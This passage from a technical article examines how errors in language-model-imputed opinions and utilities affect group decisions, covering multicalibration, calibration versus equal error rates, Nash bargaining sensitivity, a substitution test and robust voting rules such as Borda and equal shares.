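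Multicalibration can also help when survey respondents differ from the population. Gopalan and colleagues mention, among its extensions, a 2022 method by Michael Kim and others for populations whose make-up differs from that of the original data. For example, half of a survey panel might be over 65 when only 30% of voters are. If a model's signed error is zero for both older and younger people, its estimate is right for the panel, for voters, and for any other mix of the two age groups. This works only if the panel's older members have the same preferences as older people outside it, so it does not solve the problem of people who refuse surveys because of their views.

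### Multicalibration of imputed opinions

No published study appears to have multicalibrated the survey answers that language models give in response to persona prompts. Some recent work comes close, such as *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which concerns language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. It treats a judge's biases as failures of multicalibration, and adjusts the judge's confidence to better match how often people prefer each answer. For example, if a judge favoured long answers, the comparisons in which the first answer is longer could form a group. But the goal is to predict what people in general prefer, not what each demographic group prefers.

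Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, predict the judgments of different kinds of people. Two of their datasets contain safety ratings of chatbot conversations and computer-generated images, along with raters' traits such as gender, age and ethnicity. They trained a model on these ratings, penalizing it when its predictions for a group differed from the group's real distribution of answers. To check calibration, they fitted a line relating predicted probabilities to real frequencies within each group. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means overconfidence.

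| Training method | Average slope, conversations | Average slope, images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rating only | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Rater's traits as an input | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Parappan and Henao's method | 1.02 | 1.06 |

The largest improvement came from no longer training only on the majority's rating. On conversations, describing the rater to the model worked almost as well as the full method. On images, the full method had a clearer advantage, and its slopes varied less between groups.

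These results are encouraging for imputation, but the task was easier because the models learned from many human ratings of the same kind as those they had to predict. For other datasets, Parappan and Henao grouped ratings by the reasons people gave for them, and those reasons would not be available for someone who had not been asked.

When a model imputes opinions, its error for a group can also change from one question to the next. Suppose a model's estimates for older residents are 20 points too high on bus routes and 20 points too low on clinics. If evaluators pool the two questions, the errors can cancel and the model can appear calibrated for them. Treating older residents' answers to each question as a separate group would reveal both errors, but only if some older residents have answered each question.

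The most promising use is therefore in surveys that reach only part of a population. A council could ask 2,000 residents about a clinic, use their answers to multicalibrate a model's predictions, and then fill in the other residents' answers. It should compare the result with a conventional statistical model trained on the same 2,000 answers, since Chen and colleagues, and Huang and Lee, found that such models usually predicted people's answers at least as well as language models did. Multicalibration can't correct the predictions without some real answers to the same question.

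### Whether calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A common objection to calibration as a standard of fairness is that it conflicts with another standard, equal error rates. If an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, predictions that are calibrated within each group generally cannot have the same false positive and false negative rates in both, unless they are perfect. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the first version of the paper that introduced multicalibration, already discussed this conflict.

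Suppose a model gives each person in two groups of 600 either a 90% or a 30% chance of supporting a clinic, and is calibrated within both groups. An organiser then counts everyone above 50% as a yes and everyone else as a no.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a prediction of 90% | 500 | 100 |
| People with a prediction of 30% | 100 | 500 |
| Real support | 80% | 40% |
| Opponents counted as yes | 50 of 120 (42%) | 10 of 360 (3%) |
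| Supporters counted as no | 30 of 480 (6%) | 150 of 240 (63%) |
| Imputed support, counting answers | 83% | 17% |
| Imputed support, adding up probabilities | 80% | 40% |

The error rates differ greatly between the two groups, even though a prediction of 90% or 30% means the same thing in both. Most people in group A support the clinic, so even opponents there often resemble supporters, and the reverse is true in group B.

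This inequality is serious in decisions about individuals, such as bail or loans, because wrongly approving one person does not make up for wrongly refusing another. In an imputed vote, however, a group's influence depends on its total support, and adding up the calibrated probabilities gives the correct total for both groups. The distortion for group B comes from turning probabilities into definite answers, which an organiser can avoid.

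Equalising the error rates would distort the totals. Suppose a model wrongly counts a share $a$ of opponents as supporters and a share $b$ of supporters as opponents, in every group. If a group's real support is $s$, its signed error is

$$s(1-b)+(1-s)a-s=a-s(a+b).$$

The error in a group's imputed support is zero only when $s=a/(a+b)$. If two groups have the same error rates but different levels of support, it cannot be zero for both unless the model makes no mistakes. For example, if both error rates are 20% and true support is 80% in group A and 40% in group B, imputed support is 68% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. Calibration is therefore the better standard for votes and budgets that depend on group totals, because equal error rates would reintroduce the compression of group differences that an evaluation is meant to detect.

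The objection is stronger when an imputed answer determines what happens to that person. If a council invited only imputed supporters of the clinic to help plan it, it would overlook 63% of the real supporters in group B but only 6% of those in group A. A lower cut-off for group B would include more of its real supporters, but also more people in the group who oppose the clinic. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the council would need to know more about each person, and asking them is the surest way to learn it.

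## Which errors change who gains from a bargain

Calibration can help an organiser who adds up votes, because the organiser needs the right total for each group. The Nash bargaining solution uses imputed utilities differently. Some large errors have no effect on it, but other errors can move a sixth of the prize from one group to another even though they leave every ranking intact.

Suppose groups A and B must divide a maintenance budget of one unit. Each group's utility equals the share it gets, and both get zero if they don't agree. If A gets $x$, the product of their gains is $x(1-x)$, which is largest when each gets half. In the examples that follow, the model misrepresents only B's preferences.

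### Scale

If the model halves all of B's utilities, the product becomes $x(1-x)/2$. This still peaks at one half, so B's share doesn't change.

The same is true if the model multiplies B's utilities by any other positive number, or adds the same amount to all of them, as long as it changes the utility of B's fallback in the same way. Economists call this property scale invariance. It is one of four conditions that John Nash proposed in 1950 (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). The others are that no other agreement would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, that parties in identical positions get identical utilities, and that removing options nobody chose does not change the choice. Only the Nash solution meets all four. Osborne (2018) explains in lecture slides for *ECO2030* that scale invariance is required because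 the outcome should depend on people's preferences and not on the numbers chosen to represent them.

A rule that maximises the sum of utilities has no such protection. With B's utilities halved, the sum is

$$x+\frac{1-x}{2}=\frac{1+x}{2},$$

which is largest when A gets everything. With the correct utilities, every division has a sum of 1, so the rule is indifferent between them, and even a 1% error in B's scale would decide the matter. Moore and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of the sum: it compares one group's utilities directly with another's, which is hard to justify.

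A drawback of scale invariance is that it treats a real change in what someone stands to gain like a change in the units of measurement. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. If the chips become worth two cents to the second person, a scale-invariant rule still divides them in the same way. Similarly, if B really cares twice as much about the budget as A does, that difference does not affect the Nash solution.

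Whether this is a flaw depends on what the numbers mean. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes bargaining solutions in which the size of a utility has no meaning from those in which it measures something concrete, such as willingness to pay. A model's ratings from 0 to 10 fit the first kind of solution better, because groups may use the same scale differently.

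### Fallbacks

Now suppose B has some money of its own, so it would get a utility of 0.2 without an agreement. The correct product is $x(1-x-0.2)$, which is largest at $x=0.4$, so B should get 0.6. If the model fills in B's fallback as 0, B gets only 0.5. Its gain over the fallback drops from 0.4 to 0.3, so a quarter of what B should have gained goes to A.

In this example, with fallbacks $d_A$ and $d_B$, B's share is

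$$\frac{1+d_B-d_A}{2},$$

so half of any error in a fallback passes into the division. A large error can do worse than shrink B's gain. If B's true fallback is 0.6 and the model imputes 0, B gets 0.5 and would have been better off with no agreement. A real negotiator for B would refuse, but nobody asks B. An error in the other direction can block a good deal. If A's fallback is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, both can gain, but if the model imputes 0.8 for B, the fallbacks add up to more than the whole budget and no agreement seems possible.

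Scale errors also become harmful when the fallback comes from a different source than the utilities. If a model halves B's utilities for every division of the budget, while the organiser takes B's fallback of 0.2 from financial records, the product is $x\left(\frac{1-x}{2}-0.2\right)$. B then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, because B appears to need a larger share to match the fallback. A constant error can also change the division, and a positive signed group error can hurt the group. If B's true fallback is 0 and the model rates every division 0.2 too high for B but leaves the fallback alone, B gets 0.4 instead of 0.5.

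The fallback can also be ambiguous. Asking a model what someone would have "without an agreement" does not specify whether it should return what they get if something outside their control ends the talks, or what they get by choosing to leave. Two inventors who might be beaten to market while they argue face the first situation, and a buyer who could go to another seller has the second option. Osborne's slides recommend using the first as the fallback in Nash's formula. An option to leave normally matters only if it is better than the deal on offer. If B would get 0 from a breakdown but could get 0.2 by leaving, it should receive 0.5, and treating the 0.2 as its fallback would give it 0.6.

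### Curvature

An error can also change how quickly B's utility rises with its share. Suppose B's utility equals its share, but the model imputes the square root of the share.

| B's share | True utility | Imputed utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The imputed utilities are right at both ends and put every division in the correct order. But the product is now $x\sqrt{1-x}$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

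$$\frac{1}{x}=\frac{1}{2(1-x)},$$

so $x=2/3$ and B gets only a third. Moving from an equal split to this one raises A's utility by 33% and appears to lower B's by only 18%, so the product rises.

The harm to B would not show up in the imputed results. B's imputed utility from the deal is 0.58, more than the 0.5 it would have had under the correct calculation, but its true utility has fallen to 0.33. B loses even though every imputed utility in the table is at least as high as the true one.

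Taking the square root has the same effect as halving B's bargaining weight. Some versions of the Nash solution raise each party's gain to an exponent that represents its bargaining power or, as in Moore and colleagues' work, its number of members. Even if an organiser set these weights carefully, the model could undo them by imputing utilities with the wrong curve.

The curve describes an attitude to risk. Someone with square-root utility would be as happy with a sure quarter of the budget as with a coin toss for all of it, since both have an expected utility of 0.5. Someone whose utility equals their share would need a sure half to match the coin toss. The model imputes a square-root utility to B, which makes B seem risk-averse.

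Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining in general. As Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the result in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, if one bargainer is more risk-averse than another over all possible outcomes, any opponent gets more from bargaining with the first. Kıbrıs illustrates this with negotiations between the European Union and a country that wants to join, over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country prefers a high tariff and the EU a low one. The agreed tariff is 1/2 if both have straight-line utilities, and falls to 1/3 if only the country's utility is a square root. If both utilities are square roots, it returns to 1/2. So if a model makes the same curvature error for both groups, the errors can cancel, and only a difference between them shifts the outcome.

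Real negotiators have a reason to avoid seeming cautious. In Kıbrıs's example, each side does better by acting as if it were indifferent to risk, whatever the other side does. A group whose utilities come from a model can't choose to act this way, and whoever writes the prompt could weaken its position, perhaps unintentionally, by describing its members as cautious or easily satisfied.

### When caution is not a weakness

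The 1981 result depends on its assumptions, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a rule for predicting who loses from a curvature error.

One assumption is that the more risk-averse party is more risk-averse about every outcome. Rausser and Simon show that, under the Nash solution, only attitudes to bad outcomes matter, meaning those between the fallback and the deal the party would otherwise have reached. A bargainer can therefore be more risk-averse than another about all but the very worst outcomes and still be the tougher negotiator.

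For imputation, this means a model's errors about poor deals are more dangerous than its errors about excellent ones. Suppose the model estimates B's utility correctly for any share of the budget up to 0.6, but estimates the utility B gains from anything beyond that at a fifth of its true value. The Nash solution still gives B half, because the error affects only divisions it would not have chosen anyway.

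Another assumption is that the agreement involves no gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that an opponent's risk aversion is not always an advantage when bargains may include gambles. Suppose A and B can start a joint project that has an even chance of producing 4 units and otherwise produces nothing, and that B must give up a sure 0.25 units to take part. If both have linear utility, B gets 2.25 of the 4 units when the project succeeds. If the model instead assigns B a square-root utility, B gets about 2.36. The deal could leave B worse off than not taking part, so B requires a larger reward if it seems more afraid of losing.

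Who gains also depends on the bargaining procedure. In an earlier paper, Osborne modelled bargaining as a waiting contest in which neither side is sure of the other's preferences, and found that a party can be worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

A more basic difficulty is that the standard theory uses one curve to represent both a person's dislike of gambles and the declining value of each additional unit. Volij and Winter used an alternative theory that separates the two and found that, when two risk-averse people divide money, changes in their risk aversion do not affect the Nash solution.

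Nash's theory defines utility by people's choices between gambles. A rating from 0 to 10 might capture how satisfied someone would be with a third of the budget, but it does not show which gambles they would accept. A model could therefore reproduce people's real ratings perfectly and still supply the wrong utility curve. Evaluators could check for this by asking some members of each group to choose between a sure share of the budget and a gamble.

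### Priorities

Most bargains cover more than one issue, so each party can trade what it cares less about for what it cares more about. Suppose districts A and B must divide a road fund and a clinic fund. A puts a weight of 0.8 on roads and 0.2 on clinics, and B does the reverse. A district's utility is the sum of its share of each fund times its weight on that fund. If the districts don't agree, each has a utility of zero. The Nash solution gives A the whole road fund and B the whole clinic fund, so each has a utility of 0.8. An equal split of both funds would give each 0.5.

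The next table shows what happens to the districts' true utilities when the model gets B's weights wrong.

| B's imputed weights (roads, clinics) | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In the first three rows, B gets the whole clinic fund, and the only question is how much of the road fund goes to A. If A gets a share $p$ and B's imputed weight on roads is $w$, the product is

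$$0.8p\,(1-wp).$$

It is largest at $p=1/(2w)$, or at $p=1$ if that formula gives more than 1. A weight of 0.5 gives exactly 1, so A keeps the whole road fund and the error does no harm, even though the model missed B's strong preference for clinics.

If the model gives B a weight of 0.7 on roads, A's share of the road fund falls to 5/7, or about 71%. At that weight, giving up roads looks like a large sacrifice for B, so the rule compensates B with some of them. But B barely cares about roads and gains only 0.06, while A loses 0.23 because of the model's error about B.

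With a weight of 0.9, the model rates roads as even more important to B than to A, so the rule reverses the trade and B loses badly. A gets the whole clinic fund and 37.5% of the road fund, while B gets only the rest of the road fund, which it hardly wants. The error is in the same direction as in the row above and only slightly larger, but B goes from its best result to its worst.

The size and direction of a group's error therefore aren't enough for an evaluator to work out who loses. That also depends on the other group's preferences and on the distance to the point where the rule switches to a different kind of deal.

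### Other bargaining rules

The Nash solution has two well-known alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain while leaving the other no worse off than its fallback. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks. With the correct utilities, all three solutions produce the same deal in every example below. Each cell shows the true utilities of A and B, in that order.

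| What the model gets wrong about B | Correct deal | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves all utilities | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Imputes a fallback of 0.2 as 0 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Imputes a square root | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Undervalues shares above 0.6 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
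| Imputes weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.62, 0.85 |
| Imputes weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.53, 0.87 |

The rules differ most clearly in how they respond to the scale error. The egalitarian solution treats utilities as comparable amounts, so when B's utilities look half as large, it compensates by giving B a larger share of the budget, which can be two thirds. Maximizing the sum of utilities is just as sensitive to scale but gives B nothing.

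No rule in the table protects B from an error in its fallback. The sum ignores fallbacks, but that is a weak reason to use it, because it can then leave a party worse off than without a deal.

When the model imputes a square root, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B slightly more than the Nash solution does. But it depends on B's utility for getting the entire budget, which will never happen and which a survey might not ask about. The row on shares above 0.6 is the case described earlier, in which the model discounts the largest shares. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B's best possible outcome then appears to be worth less to B than it really is, and B loses a tenth of the budget.

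These examples make a good case for the Nash solution, which is unaffected by errors of scale and tolerated a moderate error in priorities. But six invented cases with two groups can't establish that it is safer in general, and multiplying the groups' gains creates a separate problem.

### When a group gains almost nothing

The same error changes the product more when the true gain is small. If B's true gain is 0.5 and the model is off by 0.01, the product is off by 2%, but if B's true gain is 0.02, the product is off by half. Suppose one plan would give A 0.9 and B 0.02, and another would give A 0.5 and B 0.03. The products are 0.018 and 0.015, so the first plan wins. If the model estimates B's gain from the first plan as 0.01, that plan's product drops to 0.009 and the second plan wins.

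A model that exaggerates a group's opposition could block a deal that both groups would have welcomed. Suppose a plan would give A a gain of 0.9 and B a gain of 0.3, but the model imputes no gain to B. The product of the two gains is then zero, so the plan loses to any plan from which both groups seem to gain a little.

Cousins explains in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) why more data may not easily solve this. In his example, everyone in one group has a utility of 1. In the other group, a small share $p$ have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, so the group's average is $p$. He measures overall welfare as the square root of the product of the two averages, which is $\sqrt{p}$.

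Suppose $p$ is 1%, so that welfare is 0.1. An evaluator who samples 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of finding only zeros. The estimates of the group's average and of welfare would then both be 0, which is wrong by 0.01 for the average and by 0.1 for welfare. The evaluator needs to sample about 300 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who benefits. When $p$ is close to zero, the sample needed to estimate the average grows roughly in proportion to the precision wanted, while the sample needed to estimate welfare grows with the square of that precision.

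Weighting by group size makes the problem worse. If the second group has weight $w$ and the first has weight $1-w$, welfare becomes $p^w$. With $w$ at 10% and $p$ still at 1%, true welfare is 0.63, but a sample containing only zeros gives an estimate of 0. If only one person in a million benefits, welfare is still 0.25, and the evaluator would need to sample about 3 million people for a 95% chance of finding one who benefits. Cousins shows that no fixed sample size is enough for every case of this kind. The smaller a group's weight, the more abruptly the measure falls as the group's average utility approaches zero.

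These examples concern the value of the product, and a bad estimate of it doesn't always lead to a bad choice. A plan that gives one group almost nothing usually has a low product anyway and would lose to a more balanced one. The risk of a bad choice is greatest when every plan leaves the same group with very little. Moore and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by keeping all utilities at 1 or above, but an organiser who subtracts real fallbacks cannot do that.

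Cousins proposes measuring harm instead of benefit, with a family of formulas that give extra weight to the worst-off groups. The error in such a measure never exceeds the largest error in any group's average harm. This approach avoids the instability near zero, but it may choose a different deal from the Nash solution.

### What flattening and exaggerated gaps would do

Researchers have measured flattening and gap amplification mostly in survey answers and simulated votes. Their effects on a bargain are inferred from the arithmetic above, and the size of those effects in a real bargain is unknown.

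*Plausible but Not Valid* reports one form of flattening, a pull towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model moves all of B's utilities halfway to the midpoint, so that 0 becomes 0.25 and 1 becomes 0.75. If it does the same to B's fallback, only the scale changes, and the Nash solution still gives B half of the budget. But if the organiser sets the fallback at 0 from other information, the product becomes $x\,(0.25+0.5(1-x))$ and B gets only a quarter. B seems fairly content even with nothing, so giving it more raises the product by proportionally less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give B 0.4, and the egalitarian solution would still give it half. An organiser who uses the Nash solution should therefore get the fallback from the same source, on the same scale, as the other utilities.

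A model may instead avoid only one end of the scale. Understating how good the best outcomes are may not affect the Nash solution, but understating how bad the worst ones are probably makes the group look easy to satisfy, which is the more harmful error according to Rausser and Simon's analysis.

When a group's utility is the average of its members' utilities, losing the variation among members need not change the bargain, but it hides how unequally they gain from it. Suppose half of B's members put a weight of 0.9 on roads and half put 0.1, so the average is 0.5. B gets the clinic fund, which is worth 0.9 to one half and 0.1 to the other. A model that imputes the average to everyone would report that every member gets 0.5.

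Exaggerated gaps most resemble errors in priorities. Suppose A's weight on roads is still 0.8, but B's true weight is 0.6. The correct deal gives A five sixths of the road fund and B the rest, along with all the clinics, for utilities of 0.67 and 0.50. If the model triples the gap between the weights from 0.2 to 0.6, it gives B a weight of 0.2. A then gets the entire road fund, and the true utilities are 0.80 and 0.40. B loses a fifth of its utility because the model has turned a mild difference into opposite priorities. Multiplying the gap by 1.5 or more would produce the same deal. The models that Chen and colleagues tested amplified gaps by more than that, though on survey questions rather than priorities like these.

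If the districts had opposite priorities, as in the original example, exaggerating the difference would change nothing, but understating it would be dangerous. Suppose the model ignores the description of B and gives it the same weights as A, 0.8 for roads and 0.2 for clinics. The districts then appear to have nothing to gain from trading, and many different deals tie for the highest product. A gets a utility of 0.5 in all of them, but B's true utility could be anything from 0.125 to 0.875, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

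## Testing whether a group loses from the imputed outcome

Evaluators can't tell which groups lose from a bargain just from the size and direction of a model's error. They have to run the decision rule on the imputed utilities and compare what each group gets with what it would have got from the correct ones.

### Judging a stand-in by its results

Jarrett and colleagues, whose models write a participant's criticism of a draft group statement, define a good representative in these terms. Suppose a group goes through a decision process many times with its real members, and then many times with a model in place of one or more of them. The model represents those people faithfully if the participants' average payoffs are equivalent in the two cases, where a payoff is the value of the outcome to a participant. If $\omega^*$ is the outcome with the real people and $\tilde\omega$ the outcome with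 stand-ins, the score is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\;L\big(E[Q(\omega^*)],\;E[Q(\tilde\omega)]\big).$$

Here $Q$ gives each participant's payoff, $L$ measures the difference between two sets of payoffs, and the maximum covers every decision process $\tau$ and payoff function the evaluator wants to consider. The best possible score is zero.

Requiring a model to copy people's answers exactly would be too strict. If it writes "this goes too far" where the person would have written "this is excessive", the decision will probably be the same. Comparing answers one at a time can also be too lenient, because a small difference at one step of a process can grow in later steps.

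In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, people in the UK discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a model combined the opinions into a draft statement, each participant criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained stand-ins on 1,332 discussions and tested them on another 330, with different people and questions. Stand-ins wrote the criticisms for either one participant or the whole group. A separate model then predicted how much each participant would agree with the revised statement, and this prediction was the payoff.

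Stand-ins without fine-tuning led to clearly lower payoffs. Fine-tuned stand-ins caused little or no loss, even when they wrote every criticism. But each stand-in received a lot of information about the person, namely their real opinion on the question and what they had written about other questions. Versions that received demographic traits instead of the writing on other questions were much worse at predicting people's criticisms.

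No human rated the revised statements. The results are reported only as averages over all participants, so they could hide a loss to one group.

Equal payoffs are also weak evidence when a participant had no influence to begin with. The model that revised the statements tended to disregard criticisms that were far from the rest, so replacing one participant's criticism with even a poor imitation made only a modest difference. A poor stand-in for a lone dissenter could therefore pass the test because the dissenter's own criticism would also have had little effect.

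### Rerunning the rule with real answers

The substitution test applies this idea to groups. It is not an established method but a procedure assembled from Jarrett and colleagues' definition, group-by-group evaluation and the arithmetic of bargaining errors. The steps are:

1. Ask a random sample of each group how much they value each option and their fallback.
2. Run the decision rule with imputed utilities for every group, then with elicited utilities for every group.
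3. Replace one group's imputed utilities with its elicited ones and rerun the rule. Do this for each group in turn.
4. Use the elicited utilities to calculate what every group really gains or loses between the runs.
5. Resample the respondents many times and repeat the calculation, to see how much the results depend on who happened to answer.

Suppose a town uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose among three transport plans. The table shows each age group's average gain over its fallback, as reported by its members, with the model's estimate in brackets.

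| Plan | Under 35 | 35 to 64 | 65 or over | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 4 (4) | 4 (4) | 6 (4) | 96 (64) |
| Parking | 3 (3) | 7 (6) | 4 (4) | 84 (72) |
| Cycle lanes | 8 (6) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 80 (60) |

The model undervalues cycle lanes by 2 points for the youngest group and buses by 2 points for the oldest. A table of signed group errors would make these two groups look equally misrepresented. The next table shows the results of the substitution test, with each group's true gain from the chosen plan.

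| Utilities used | Plan chosen | Under 35 | 35 to 64 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All imputed | Parking | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| All elicited | Buses | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Elicited for under 35 only | Cycle lanes | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Elicited for 35 to 64 only | Parking | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Elicited for 65 or over only | Buses | 4 | 4 | 6 |

With imputation, the oldest group loses 2 of its 6 points and the youngest loses 1 of its 4, while the middle group gains 3. Correcting the oldest group's utilities is enough to restore the right plan.

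In the third row, cycle lanes win only because the model still undervalues buses for the oldest group. An evaluator could misread that row as showing that young people lose 5 points because of the model's error about them. Evaluators should therefore also run the test in reverse, starting with elicited utilities for everyone and replacing one group's at a time with imputed ones. In this example, the plan changes only when the oldest group's utilities are replaced.

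Resampling shows how many people the test needs. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and vary independently from plan to plan, buses would win in only about two thirds of the resamples with 100 respondents per group, and in about 99% with 1,000. Establishing what each group wants takes far fewer people. Even with 100 respondents, the oldest group clearly prefers buses to parking, by 2 points give or take 0.8, but it is still uncertain which plan the rule would choose if it had everyone's true utilities.

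Evaluators should also avoid using the same answers to choose a plan and to measure its value, because chance tends to inflate the measured gains of whichever plan wins. Using a different half of the respondents for each task solves this but leaves a smaller sample for each.

### What the test costs and what it can miss

The test is hard to justify for a single decision, because a town that has asked 3,000 residents about three plans could use their answers and leave the model out. It is more useful to an organisation that makes hundreds of similar decisions and can afford to survey people about a few of them. If the organisation picks those few at random, each group's average loss in them is a fair estimate of its average loss in all of them.

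If the test finds no loss, that result applies only to the groups, options and rule tested, and some members of a group may still lose. Problems with the elicited answers, such as groups using the rating scale differently or people refusing to respond, also affect the test. For a bargain, respondents must also be able to judge their fallback, and many may have only a vague idea of what would happen without an agreement.

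### Predictions that are right where the decision needs them

The town didn't need accurate utilities for everything. Once the other groups' utilities were right, the model's error about young people and cycle lanes made no difference. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn a similar observation into a standard called decision calibration. It requires that a decision-maker can use the predictions to calculate correctly how costly a decision rule will be on average. If $\hat p(X)$ is the prediction for a person, $\delta$ the rule that turns it into an action, and $\ell$ the cost of that action given the outcome, the condition is

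$$E[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))]=E[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn at random from the prediction and $Y$ is the real outcome. This must hold for every cost function and rule in a chosen collection.

Suppose a council offers each resident either a home visit or a phone call, and chooses a visit when the model predicts a chance above 50% that the person wants one. The model predicts 90% for some residents and 60% for an equal number of others, while the true figures are 80% and 70%. Everyone would get a visit under either set of figures, and the average prediction of 75% is correct, so the errors do no harm to this decision. Full calibration would still require the council to correct them.

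Decision calibration guarantees two things to a decision-maker who picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. They cannot do better on average by following a rule designed for someone with different losses, and their predicted average loss will be correct. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the second guarantee with a model that predicts seven skin conditions for a hospital deciding whether to treat. The hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than predicted before recalibration, and almost matched the predictions afterward.

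The standard also avoids the exponential data needs of full calibration, because the data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of answers and actions. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantees hold for the population as a whole, so opposite errors for two groups can still cancel out and leave one group with a service it doesn't want. They leave to multicalibration the rules that depend directly on a person's traits. A council could address the problem by requiring their condition to hold within every group.

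Their theory also assigns an action to each person separately, whereas the Nash bargaining solution makes one decision for everybody, using all the groups' utilities at once. The theory's guarantees therefore don't automatically carry over, and evaluators still need to rerun the rule.

### Voting rules that absorb random errors

Another approach is to choose a decision rule that tolerates mistakes in the predicted preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied a system for a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between organisations that could receive a donation. A model of each person's preferences then ranked the organisations for every new donation, and a voting rule combined the rankings. The models predicted about 90% of people's choices correctly.

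Kahng and colleagues recommend the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. They prove that if one option leads another by a moderate margin in people's true rankings, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The proof fails for rules that follow the majority in every pairwise comparison.

For example, suppose 540 of 1,000 voters rank three options A, B, C and the other 460 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 540 to 460, so a pairwise-majority rule puts A first. If the model swaps the first and second choices of a tenth of the voters in each group, A loses to B by 486 to 514. The error rate is the same in both groups, but only A's supporters rank A and B next to each other, so every change in that comparison favors B. Under the Borda count, B wins with or without the errors, by 1,460 points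 to 1,080 with the true rankings and by 1,468 to 1,026 with the imputed ones.

The proof multiplies the voters' error probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Suppose the model makes the same mistake about everyone in the smaller camp and ranks their options C, A, B. A then wins the Borda count with 1,540 points to B's 540, so the smaller camp gets the option it likes least. Adding voters does not fix shared errors like this one.

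### Proportional rules and AI voters

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras are more optimistic about what a good rule can do in *Generative AI voting* (2024). They simulated 363 elections with more than 50,000 AI voters, using data from three US presidential elections and a vote on how the Swiss city of Aarau should spend part of its budget. There are so many elections because they combined the same few datasets with different models, ballot types, descriptions of voters and counting rules.

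Two ballots were compared by taking each pair of options where the real person preferred one to the other, and counting how often the AI voter preferred the same one. Election results were compared in a similar way, with winners treated as preferred to losers.

| Vote | Options | Agreement between individual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey before the vote | 5 | 28.0% |
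| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The Aarau ballots matched poorly, but the winning projects matched much better. Agreement averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under the usual method of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out.

The method of equal shares, a proportional rule that Aarau used, divides the budget equally among voters, and each voter's share can pay only for projects that the voter supports. If ten residents have a budget of 100,000 francs, each controls 10,000. Four residents who want a playground costing 40,000 can fund it even if nobody else supports it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes such methods as a safeguard against the risks of AI in voting.

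Part of the agreement may be because the result depends only weakly on who votes. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, and in Aarau 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters were absent. Such a rule will give similar results whether the imitations of voters are good or bad. Equal shares also picks more winners, which raises the measured agreement. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners as the usual method picks, the advantage of equal shares shrank to 22.8%.

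High agreement also does not show who loses from the remaining differences. If the model leaves out one of the four playground supporters, the other three control 30,000 francs and the playground fails. If the model makes the same error for the whole group, the playground loses all of the group's support. The rule protects minorities by giving them control over part of the budget, but that money is spent according to the preferences the model fills in. The US results from Qi and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, point to the same problem. Individual accuracy in their simulated elections was similar, but shared errors still moved men's vote share by about 10 points.

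The AI voters in Aarau also had unusually good information, including which kinds of projects each person wanted to fund. Removing these project preferences reduced agreement by 18.1%, more than removing any other kind of information.

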